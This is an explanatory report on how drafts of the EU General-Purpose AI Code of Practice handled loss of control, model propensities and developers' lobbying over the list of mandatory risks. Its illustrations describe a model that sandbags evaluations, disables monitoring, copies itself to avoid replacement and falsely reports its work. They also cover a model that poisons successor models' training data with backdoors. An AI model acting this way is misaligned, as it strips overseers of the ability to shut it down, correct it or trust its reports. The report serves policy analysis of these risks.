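# What AI developers said about loss of control while the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted

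## What is the Code of Practice, and what does it mean by loss of control?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). General-purpose models can handle many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

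The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright apply to every company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market (a provider, or developer). Safety and Security applies only to the few providers whose models fall into the Act's most capable class. Those providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control is, roughly, the risk that humans can no longer steer a model or switch it off.

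### The law behind the Code

The duties themselves come from the Act. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources";
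- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 51 sets out which models belong to this class. The main test is the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission explains that the Act currently presumes a model to have the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission says the threshold is under review. The experts who wrote the chapter complained about the threshold in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They had assumed while drafting that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

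Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and much of the later argument depends on its wording. A risk qualifies only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the firms that build on a model and sell the results.

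The definition refers to capabilities but not tendencies. A developer could therefore argue that a model's inclination to deceive is not legally a systemic risk, or at least that nobody can call it one without first naming the frontier capability behind it. The Act contains two replies to this argument. Article 55 covers the sources of systemic risks as well as the risks themselves, and the preamble mentions control. The official text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the matters to which international approaches had drawn attention. The same sentence covers models that copy themselves or train other models.

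A recital guides the reading of the articles but creates no duty. Recital 110 also lists many more risks than the Code's four, including harmful bias, disinformation, loss of privacy and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The recital therefore gave the drafters good legal grounds for including loss of control but did not oblige them to make it compulsory, so developers had a chance to influence that decision.

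### What the chapter adds to the Act

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calls the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies the missing detail in ten commitments. The first concerns a safety framework, a document in which the provider explains how it will assess and limit severe risks.

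A signatory (a provider that has formally committed to the Code or to one of its chapters) then identifies the risks of each model in two ways. First, it draws up its own list of risks from five broad types, such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights, and works out which of them the model poses. Second, it must include all four "specified systemic risks" on the mandatory list.

A signatory has considerably more work to do for a risk it identifies than for one it rules out. For each identified risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether the level is acceptable, all before the model goes on the market. The testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and Samwald and colleagues say at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The signatory must also bring in independent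 external evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again. For a risk outside the list of four, a signatory can conclude early on that its model does not pose it, and then does not have to do any of this work.

The list does not determine the outcome, though, because providers decide for themselves what level of risk they will accept, as CSET points out. They have to set that level in advance, which makes it harder to change when a release date approaches.

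### What signing is worth

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. A provider may opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the duties that chapter covers. It may also withdraw its signature at any time.

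Adhering to the Code does not give developers a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, technical norms that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A legal commentary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), also states that adherence brings no such presumption, and Samwald and colleagues write in their statement of objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET therefore overstates the Code's legal protection when it describes the presumption as a strong incentive to sign.

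A provider that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act. It must show what Article 55 calls "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. The Commission expects the provider to report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that ran the drafting and now supervises providers of general-purpose models. It also expects the provider to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. The provider may face more requests for information and model access than a signatory would.

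The mandatory list has some influence even on companies that reject it. A non-signatory that ignored loss of control would have to defend the omission in its gap analysis, if it wrote one, and Recital 110 would count against it. It could still argue that the risk need not be covered, a point signatories have already conceded. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission promised to treat incomplete compliance by signatories as good faith for the first year, and said it would enforce the rules with fines from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

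### How the final text defines loss of control

In the entry on the mandatory list, Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They say these risks may arise if the model is inclined to pursue something other than what people intend or value (misalignment), seek power, deceive people or resist attempts to change its goals. Other possible sources are closer to abilities: reasoning about itself, copying or improving itself, and building and improving other AI systems on its own.

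The other three entries all begin with the words "Risks from enabling" and cover attacks with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. They are mostly about what somebody might do with a model, although the weapons entry also covers accidents, and a model could presumably manipulate people without being asked to. Loss of control is about people's ability to control the model itself, and the sources of this risk that the drafters name are all traits or actions of the model. A developer that reports such a risk is therefore usually reporting a fault in its own product.

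The definition sets no threshold of severity, so read literally it might seem to include a chatbot that ignores an instruction to stop talking. The drafters addressed this elsewhere in the chapter with a clause that requires readers, when in doubt, to interpret the appendix on risks in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under that interpretation, the definition would exclude trivial disobedience.

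A separate appendix contains the model propensities, which the drafters describe as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". There are ten entries:

- misalignment with human intent;
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights;
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive;
- a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources;
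- discriminatory bias;
- unreliable performance;
- lawlessness, meaning action without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have;
- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking";
- "colluding" with other AI models or systems;
- mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems.

These ten propensities have a weaker legal status than the four risks. The drafters classify them as potential sources of systemic risk, along with capabilities, "affordances" such as access to tools, and features of the setting in which people use the model. A signatory must consider them when identifying its model's risks, but it doesn't have to fully assess collusion, for example, as a separate risk. Several of the propensities also appear in the definition of loss of control, which makes them part of a compulsory assessment. Removing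 a propensity from the appendix would therefore have had quite a different effect from removing it from the definition.

### Capability and propensity: an example

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Suppose a company uses a model as an automated engineer that maintains its servers, and the model can write malware. To establish this capability, testers switch off the model's refusals, ask for working attack code and see whether it runs. They learn what a criminal could get out of the model, but very little about how it will behave when a well-meaning engineer gives it an ordinary task.

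Measuring a model's tendency to deceive would require a different experiment. Evaluators might give the model routine maintenance work, let it discover that honest reporting would make it fail its target, and count how often it files a false report. If a model often lies but can write only simple scripts, the damage stays small because an engineer who checks the servers will find the lie. The main worry with a model that reports honestly but can write malware is that a person will ask it to.

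The loss-of-control risk appears when one model has both traits. For example, if engineers plan to replace the model, it could write a program that disables the monitoring software and keeps a copy of the model running on another machine, then report that the maintenance is complete. The engineers would press the off switch and believe that it worked, but they could no longer shut the model down. A filter that blocks requests for malware would not help, because no outsider took part and nobody asked for malware.

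Deception appears in both appendices of the chapter. One lists "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", and the other lists the tendency to put such capabilities to harmful use. The glossary also counts a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing" as deception. This complicates the division between capabilities and propensities, because a model that hides its skills from testers will also pass the malware test. The chapter (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to use testing methods that minimise this concealment, which researchers call sandbagging. A provider cannot fully trust its measurements of a model's capabilities until it knows something about the model's propensities, and this seems to be the best practical argument for keeping propensities in the text.

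### Who wrote the text, and how developers could reach them

Independent experts, not AI developers, drafted the Code. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance, and their chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The chairs of these three groups were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and the vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. Companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups took part through a plenary. By the end, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

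Everyone in the plenary could comment in writing. After the second draft, for instance, the AI Office opened an online survey, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* timeline shows. Many of the written comments never became public.

Developers also spoke directly with the chairs in provider workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024) justified this by describing them as the Code's main addressees. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Only plenary members received the minutes, which were "high-level". A developer could therefore have objected in a workshop to the Code's treatment of loss of control without any public record of it.

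Companies could also lobby without going through the experts. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes a confidential lobby paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". Companies had reason to lobby national governments too, because those governments' representatives on the AI Board met the chairs during the drafting and later judged whether the Code was adequate. For example, the German parliament's lobby register contains *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper that warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Campaigners complained that all this gave large companies an unfair advantage. Kroet's Euronews report, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, says a Commission spokesperson denied this.

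The drafting took about a year. On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the European Commission called for participants and opened a public consultation, with a final text planned for April 2025. The Commission reported that the consultation had drawn almost 430 submissions by the opening plenary on 30 September. The first provider workshop followed on 23 October, before any draft had been published.

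The first draft appeared in mid-November 2024. The European Commission said that the chairs had based it on the consultation and on that one workshop, so developers had been able to speak to the chairs before the draft was published. The second draft came on 19 December, with written comments due by 15 January 2025, and the third on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March. The final version was planned for spring but came out on 10 July. No public draft appeared between the third and the final version, so the wording could still change out of public view for more than three months after the last comment deadline.

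### Why the drafting is a useful test

Some people in AI policy claim that developers prefer to talk about misuse by outsiders rather than faults in their own models, supposedly because misuse reflects less badly on them. When a terrorist misuses a model, the blame falls mainly on the terrorist, and the developer can respond with filters and better security. A developer who says the model itself may deceive its makers is admitting that the product has a defect nobody yet knows how to repair reliably.

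This remains a hypothesis, and the published support for it is indirect. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a LessWrong essay, contrasts the major labs' efforts against misuse with the "very small" resources they devote to misalignment. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes the safeguards against misuse and theft that companies use for biological risks, and argues that misalignment will be much harder to deal with. Both describe where the effort goes, but a company might spend more on misuse simply because it knows how to address it.

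AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes the opposite claim, accusing AI executives of dwelling on extreme threats from their own tools to draw attention away from present harms. If so, we would expect developers to have been glad that loss of control was on the list, and to have objected instead to entries such as discrimination.

The drafting of the Code allows some check on these claims because what developers said about loss of control could affect their own obligations, unlike what an executive says in an interview or essay. The developers were all commenting on the same drafts of a legal text, and those that signed would need tests, reports and outside evaluators for whatever stayed on the mandatory list. If the misuse hypothesis is right, they should have defended the entries on weapons and cyberattacks while trying to delete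 or narrow loss of control and the propensities behind it.

Even a clear request of that kind would need careful reading. A company might want loss of control off the list because it doubts that anyone can measure it yet, or because its lawyers read Article 3(65) strictly. It might also accept the entry but oppose the external evaluations that come with it. In that case it would be objecting to the cost, and we would learn little from it about the company's view of the risk.

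## How did the text on loss of control and model propensities change between drafts?

Loss of control was on the mandatory list of risks in every public version of the Code, although one draft called it "loss of human oversight". Automated AI research began as a separate entry on that list and became part of loss of control about a month later. Discrimination came off the list in March 2025. The separate list of model propensities grew from seven items to ten.

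This section draws on four texts: *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), the same group's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues. In the second and third drafts, the chairs and vice-chairs ("the chairs") included notes on what they had changed and why. The final chapter has no such notes, so it gives the new wording without the reasons for it.

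The notes often attribute changes to "stakeholder feedback" without specifying whether it came from a developer, a university or a campaign group. In the opening statement of the third draft, the chairs counted 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Other documents are needed to show whether a particular developer contributed to a change.

### The four versions side by side

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
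|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory list | Six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Five risks: cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Four risks: cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
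| Core wording on loss of control | "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models" | "inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI" | "inability to oversee and control autonomous" models with systemic risk | Humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Automated AI research | A separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight; also a listed capability | Part of loss of control; also a listed capability | A possible origin of loss of control; also a listed capability |
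| Manipulation | On the list, together with disinformation and loss of trust in the media | On the list, if large-scale and harmful | On the list, including a model's own propensity to manipulate | On the list, for large populations or high-stakes decision-makers; no mention of propensity |
| Discrimination | On the list | On the list, if it comes from a model's propensities | Off the list; one of the optional risks | Off the list; an example for signatories looking for further risks |

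### From six mandatory risks to four

The first draft required signatories to treat six risks as systemic. The chairs added that signatories "may identify further systemic risks", and gave major accidents and large-scale surveillance as examples. They also asked participants three open questions, none of them about removing any of the six risks: how to decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks to add to the main list first, and what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

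Participants could still propose removing a risk. The feedback form, available in Communia's copy of *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), asked them to rate their opinion of each section, measure and sub-measure. All six risks were listed under one number, 6.1, so the chairs could not have known from a low rating alone which risk a respondent disliked.

The second draft divided risks into two tiers. Measure 3.2 listed five "selected systemic risks", which signatories committed to treating as systemic and including in their assessments. Measure 3.3 listed "additional risks for consideration". The chairs said they wanted every signatory to start from the selected risks, with "significant flexibility" to add others as these emerged or became better defined. The first draft already had a compulsory list followed by a few optional examples, but the second gave the optional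 risks their own heading and measure.

The chairs also published the criteria behind their selection. Some came from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how fast it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. Three were practical:

- major international frameworks recognise the risk;
- existing work has shown that people can assess at least some aspects of it;
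- a developer can meaningfully assess it, with methods that "exist or can reasonably be developed".

The last two criteria bear directly on loss of control, because doubts about measurement are one reason a developer might want the entry removed. The chairs evidently thought loss of human oversight met the criteria well enough, though they did not explain their reasoning for individual risks. In the third draft they deleted the practical criteria, saying these might change and could depend on a signatory's circumstances.

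The list stayed in the Code, but for a time this was uncertain. In a note printed in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that never sign, so it thought the lists in Measures 3.2 and 3.3 might fit better in its own guidelines. Loss of human oversight could then have moved from the Code to a document that also addressed non-signatories.

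The third draft dropped discrimination from the mandatory list. The chairs said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They also said other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had considered earlier, citing the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, among others. They called these risks serious without naming them, but discrimination was the only selected risk from the December draft that was missing from the March draft.

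### The third draft's test for optional risks

Measure II.3.1 of the third draft required signatories to assess a risk from outside the list if it was reasonably foreseeable that the model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Under the measure, a signatory "shall additionally select" any such risk.

The condition about capabilities could exclude many risks. Suppose employers use a new frontier model to screen job applications, and its developer can foresee that the model will mark down older applicants. Because a much weaker model could discriminate in the same way, the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to frontier capabilities and leave it out of the assessment. The condition itself repeats part of Article 3(65) of the AI Act, but the chairs left the developer to apply it to its own product.

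Loss of control was on the list, so it did not have to pass the test. If the chairs had made it optional, a developer could have said that nobody could foresee its current model escaping human control, and done no further work on it. Being on the list mattered even more after March because the chairs, citing feedback, now required risk tiers (defined levels of risk, at least one of them unacceptable) only for the selected risks.

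It is a bit unclear how optional the other risks were. The measure uses the word "shall", but in a note on the appendix the chairs described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the selected risks left out discrimination and privacy, although Recital 110 of the Act covers both. In a joint letter that CDT published the same month, civil society groups wrote that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". This is slightly overstated, since a signatory whose model met both conditions did have to act, though the signatory would have been the first to judge whether the model met them.

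In the final text, Samwald and colleagues required every signatory to draw up its own list of possible risks, so a signatory can no longer skip this step by saying that it foresees no further risks. Non-discrimination is one of the examples that signatories "will draw upon", along with privacy, public mental health and concentration of power. A link to high-impact capabilities is still an "essential characteristic" of any systemic risk, so the developer in the hiring example could still make its argument.

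Some later accounts of these changes are unreliable. The second draft, from December 2024, included large-scale discrimination among its five selected risks, but *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, reports criticism that the draft labelled it as optional. The brief also claims that the final version "does not distinguish between systemic risks", although that version still separates the four specified risks from those that signatories identify for themselves.

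### What Measures 3.3 and 3.4 contained

Some developers asked the chairs to mark Measures 3.3 and 3.4 of the second draft as voluntary. The two measures were quite different, and the request's effect on loss of control depends on what each contained.

Measure 3.3 listed further risks in three groups. The first covered infrastructure and reliability, including major accidents, harm from malfunctioning models, and whole systems that depend on a few models. The second covered fundamental rights, including privacy, surveillance and illegal content. The third covered other large-scale harm, such as harm to democratic processes, economic stability, the environment or human agency. Loss of human oversight was in Measure 3.2, so making Measure 3.3 voluntary would not have affected that risk's place in the Code.

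Measure 3.4 was about the sources of risks. It had three parts:

- 3.4.1, model capabilities, such as self-replication, long-horizon planning and automated AI research;
- 3.4.2, model propensities, such as misalignment, deception and power-seeking;
- 3.4.3, affordances and deployment context, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

Making Measure 3.4 voluntary, as requested, would therefore have made it optional to assess some propensities. Resistance to goal modification, power-seeking and collusion between models appeared only in that measure, so a signatory could have assessed loss of human oversight without considering any of the three. Signatories would still have had to consider whether a model might evade oversight or tend to "deceive", because the entry on loss of human oversight mentioned both.

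It's unclear whether Measure 3.4 was originally compulsory. Measures 3.3 and 3.4 both opened with "Signatories commit to considering", which sounds like a duty, and Commitment 10 included a promise to investigate model propensities through evaluations and other methods. But Commitment 7, on identifying risks, only "invited" signatories to draw on the risks in Measure 3.3, and Measure 8.1, on analysing risks, said they "may consider" the sources in Measure 3.4.

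The chairs had admitted in their opening statement that they had worked on the individual provisions "rather than ensuring all the parts of the Code seamlessly fit together". A developer could therefore have presented its request as a way to remove a contradiction. But the chairs could also remove the contradiction by making the duty firmer, and in March 2025 they mostly did that for the sources of risk.

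### How the list of propensities changed

The first draft listed seven entries under the heading "Dangerous model propensities", which the chairs described as characteristics beyond capabilities that may cause systemic risk. The entries were: misalignment with human intent or values; a tendency to deceive; bias; confabulation (producing false statements); lack of reliability and security; goal-pursuing, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, grouped as one entry; and collusion with other AI systems.

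Signatories could ignore this short list when choosing which risks to assess. Once they had chosen, however, Sub-Measure 9.2 required them to identify the dangerous propensities that might lead to each risk and to provide an indicator for each propensity. Sub-Measure 9.3 then required them to sort the propensities into tiers of severity, including at least one tier that would be intolerable without safeguards, so a developer would have had to set a limit for deception in advance.

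In the second draft, the chairs removed "dangerous" from the heading. They did not explain why, but they wrote that many of the listed capabilities have beneficial uses and do not by themselves make a model a systemic risk. They may have thought similarly about propensities. They also added lawlessness and mis-coordination between AI systems, which brought the number of propensities to nine. The tiers now applied to whole risks, so signatories no longer had to grade each propensity separately.

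The third draft still listed nine propensities, but some had changed. The tendency to deceive became a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, with deception and manipulation as examples. Resistance to goal modification now counted only if it was "harmful", which presumably excludes a model that keeps following its safety rules when a user tries to talk it out of them. The chairs said only that they had refined the section and added descriptions and examples for clarity.

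The duty to use the list became stronger at the same time. For every selected risk, Measure II.3.2 required at least one scenario of how the harm could come about, and each scenario had to include sources based on "at least" the ones in the appendix. This requirement, which covered loss of control, replaced the "may" in the December draft. The chairs introduced the scenario step to help signatories understand the selected risks and to connect identifying a risk with analysing it.

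In the same draft, the chairs illustrated an unacceptable tier for loss of control with a model that sabotages later models by poisoning their training data and adding backdoors (hidden ways in) to the code that runs them. To keep a model below that tier, they suggested monitoring, fine-tuning, security measures and AI control protocols, which are procedures for using a model safely even if it is untrustworthy. They said they were illustrating a format and did not endorse the content. A developer could not apply such a tier by measuring skill alone, because the tier describes something the model does without being asked.

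Samwald and colleagues split misalignment into two entries, one for human intent and one for human values, which brought the final list to ten propensities. They also widened the entry on hallucination to include misinformation and obscuring sources. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the duty to consider propensities when identifying risks as an advance over current practice. However, the final measure on scenarios is less strict than the March version, because it requires only "appropriate" scenarios and no longer includes the rule about drawing on the appendix.

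The mandatory list itself also mentioned propensities, but less often over time. In the second draft, the entry on discrimination covered "risks from model propensities" and expressly excluded intentional misuse. In the third draft, the entry on manipulation included the propensity of models to manipulate. By July 2025, discrimination was off the list and the manipulation entry no longer mentioned propensity, which left loss of control as the only mandatory risk whose entry named model tendencies.

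This result fits poorly with the hypothesis that developers wanted to talk about misuse and avoid discussing faults in their own models. The list did move towards misuse, as we would expect if the hypothesis were true and developers had influence over the list, but the entry that should have bothered them most was kept.

### Did the wording on loss of control become narrower?

The first draft described loss of control in a single line as the inability to control powerful autonomous models, which is practically circular. It gave no causes or examples, so a signatory would have had to decide for itself what to test.

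The second draft was broader in most respects. The chairs added oversight to control, gave evading oversight and deception as examples, and included automated AI research. But they also required that the problem be one that might threaten public safety or lead to other systemic risks. The chairs did not explain the new name or the merger with AI research in their notes. The closest they came to a reason was a general remark that capabilities are not risks in themselves. By that logic, automated AI research could not remain a separate risk, because it is a capability.

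In the third draft, the chairs went back to "loss of control" because stakeholders had told them the original label was clearer. This entry was the longest of the four and included capabilities and propensities related to autonomy, alignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, evading oversight, deception and resistance to goal modification. The glossary defined "including" as introducing a minimum, which suggests that a signatory could not have picked just one or two of these. The condition about harm became stricter because safety or security threats now had to be "large-scale". The entry also covered loss of control that people cause through "intentional modifications" of a model or attempts to get round its safeguards.

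The July wording is clearer because it splits control into directing, modifying and shutting down a model, each of which an evaluator can at least try to test. It no longer requires the model to be "autonomous" and has no condition about large-scale harm, so it looks broader than the March version. The practical difference is probably small, because the Act's definition of systemic risk still excludes trivial cases.

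Other edits made the entry somewhat looser or narrower. In the July text, the risk "may emerge" from the model's traits, which in March were part of the risk itself. The entry now includes power-seeking and omits evading human oversight, which remains in the list of capabilities. It also no longer mentions people who modify a model or bypass its safeguards. A loss of control caused by someone deliberately removing a model's safeguards could still fall under the July definition, because the list of origins is not closed.

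The Code's text on automated AI research became narrower. The November 2024 draft raised the concern that models might "greatly increase the pace of AI development" and lead to unpredictable new models. The December draft still mentioned acceleration. By March 2025, the text covered models that do research autonomously and could produce new high-risk models without adequate safeguards. The final text treats a model that creates or improves AI systems on its own only as a possible source of loss of control.

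A model could halve the time its developer needs to build the next one while engineers approve every step and can stop the work at any time. The first draft would have required the developer to assess that acceleration as a systemic risk in its own right. Under the final text, the developer could argue that the mandatory list does not cover the acceleration because nobody has lost control.

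## What did Google, Microsoft and a joint provider paper ask to change in the list of risks?

In February 2025, a group of AI developers asked the chairs to take large-scale discrimination off the mandatory list. In April, Microsoft asked them to take harmful manipulation off as well. The chairs removed discrimination and kept manipulation. The five company papers discussed here contain no request to remove loss of control, and they don't mention it by that name or as "loss of human oversight".

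The papers are public because companies that lobby the German government or parliament file their main position papers in a register. Google Germany's entry, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), lists six papers on the Code. Microsoft's entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), lists seven on the AI Act in general. The findings below are based on five of these thirteen papers. The other eight, one of them 102 pages long, could contain requests about loss of control.

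### What the companies requested

On 10 February 2025, Microsoft sent the German economics ministry a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. Microsoft wanted a general limit on the Code, so that it would expect only evaluations and safeguards that a provider can carry out "exclusively at the model layer". It did not ask to remove any particular risk from the list. The model layer, or model level, is the model itself, while the system level is the product that someone builds around it, with its tools, interface and users. Microsoft also wanted to drop the duty to evaluate a model for every deployment scenario relevant to a risk, because the Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

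Google sent three papers on 17 February, including two of the five discussed here. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to the finance ministry, contains one sentence on the list. Google wanted the Code's classification of risks (its taxonomy) to focus on those that a developer can do something effective about in the model itself, so that nobody would confuse the firms that make models with the firms that build on them. It did not say which risks this would exclude. Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, received a one-page paper in German, *AI Act Code of Practice*. In it Google complained about copyright, disclosure and compulsory outside assessments, but asked for no changes to the list.

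The most specific requests are in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google Germany sent to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport on 25 February, two weeks before the third draft came out. Each of its seven pages is headed "confidential". The authors call themselves providers of general-purpose AI models and refer to "the companies endorsing this letter", but don't name them. They appeal to the chairs, the vice-chairs and the AI Office, so the ministry probably received a copy of a paper written for those readers.

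The providers covered the list in two paragraphs. They welcomed the narrower entry on manipulation in the second draft, from which the chairs had removed misinformation and "homogenization of knowledge". They then made two requests:

- the chairs should remove large-scale discrimination from Measure 3.2, the mandatory list;
- the chairs should label Measures 3.3 and 3.4, on further risks and on the sources of risk, as voluntary.

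The providers wanted those two measures to be voluntary "compared to section 3.2". They evidently assumed that whatever remained in Measure 3.2, including loss of human oversight, would be compulsory.

Microsoft wrote to the economics ministry again on 8 April, nine days after the deadline for comments on the third draft. In the five-page *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked the chairs to limit the taxonomy to risks that a provider can assess at the model level. Microsoft named only harmful manipulation as failing this test, and asked to move it to another part of the appendix, as a factor "for which consideration would be encouraged".

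### The argument about the model level

The companies concluded that a list of risks for model developers should not include discrimination by a tool that another business builds on a general-purpose model. Suppose a letting agency uses such a model to screen rental applicants. The agency writes the instructions, chooses what the model sees about each applicant and decides whether an employee checks the result. If the tool turns away applicants with foreign names, the fault may lie in any of those choices or in the model. The developer tested the model months earlier and does not know of the agency.

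In the joint paper, the providers combined this with a legal argument. Article 3(65) of the Act requires a risk to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and they wrote that discrimination is not. The two points are separate, since a risk could arise only in the most advanced models and still depend heavily on how customers use them.

The providers' practical argument was that discrimination is "especially difficult to measure" at the model level, but developers can still measure some of it there. For example, a developer can give its model pairs of rental applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the answers differ. The result would not show what happens at a particular agency, but it would show whether the model has a tendency that customers need to know about. The test's limits are a reason to add tests at the system level, but they do not by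 themselves justify dropping the risk from the developer's list.

The companies also used different versions of the model-level test. In the joint paper, the test was whether a developer can measure the risk, while in Google's summary it was whether a developer can mitigate it. These versions can give different results, because a developer may be able to measure a risk that only its customers can mitigate.

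Microsoft's argument in April against including manipulation in the list of risks was largely the one the joint paper had made about discrimination. Both papers describe the risk as "contextual and/or heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions". The two passages share 27 consecutive words, up to the point where the joint paper has "model layer" and Microsoft's has "model level". Microsoft also linked manipulative behaviour to "functionality and usability enhancements" that emerge once a model becomes part of a system. The providers had used the same phrase in the joint paper when discussing Measures 3.3 and 3.4.

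Product design does matter for manipulation, so the reused argument could still be right. A chatbot that remembers a user's past conversations, for example, might well be more persuasive than the model alone. But Microsoft cited no evaluation of manipulation and no failed attempt to measure it, and a sentence that fits two such different risks equally well probably did not come from close study of either. The only reason it added specifically for manipulation was that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques at the system level.

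Microsoft may also have been reacting to the third draft, in which the chairs extended the manipulation entry to include a model's own propensity to manipulate, though Microsoft did not give this as a reason.

### Would the same argument remove loss of control?

The practical half of the argument applies well to loss of control. An automated engineer that maintains a company's servers cannot copy itself to another machine if it can only suggest commands, and a person reads and types each one. The same model might be able to if it has administrator rights, an internet connection and nobody watching at night. The customer decides on the permissions, the connection and the supervision, so the risk of loss of control depends on deployment at least as much as the risk of discrimination does.

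The legal half of the argument supports keeping loss of control on the list, because loss of control meets the Act's condition about high-impact capabilities much more easily than discrimination does. A weak model can turn away tenants with foreign names, but breaking into a second server and concealing it takes a more capable one. A company that wanted loss of control off the list would have had to rely solely on the argument that it is hard to measure.

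Whether a developer can measure loss of control "at the model level" depends on how literally we take the phrase. To test whether a model would resist being shut down, evaluators have to put it in a situation where it could. They might build simulated servers, give the model tools and plant a message about its replacement, which already makes a small system around the model. Taken literally, Microsoft's February phrase about the model layer would exclude this test, but it would also exclude many tests of cyber offence, in which evaluators give a model tools and a target to attack. Microsoft didn't object to the entry on cyber offence, so it probably meant the phrase more loosely.

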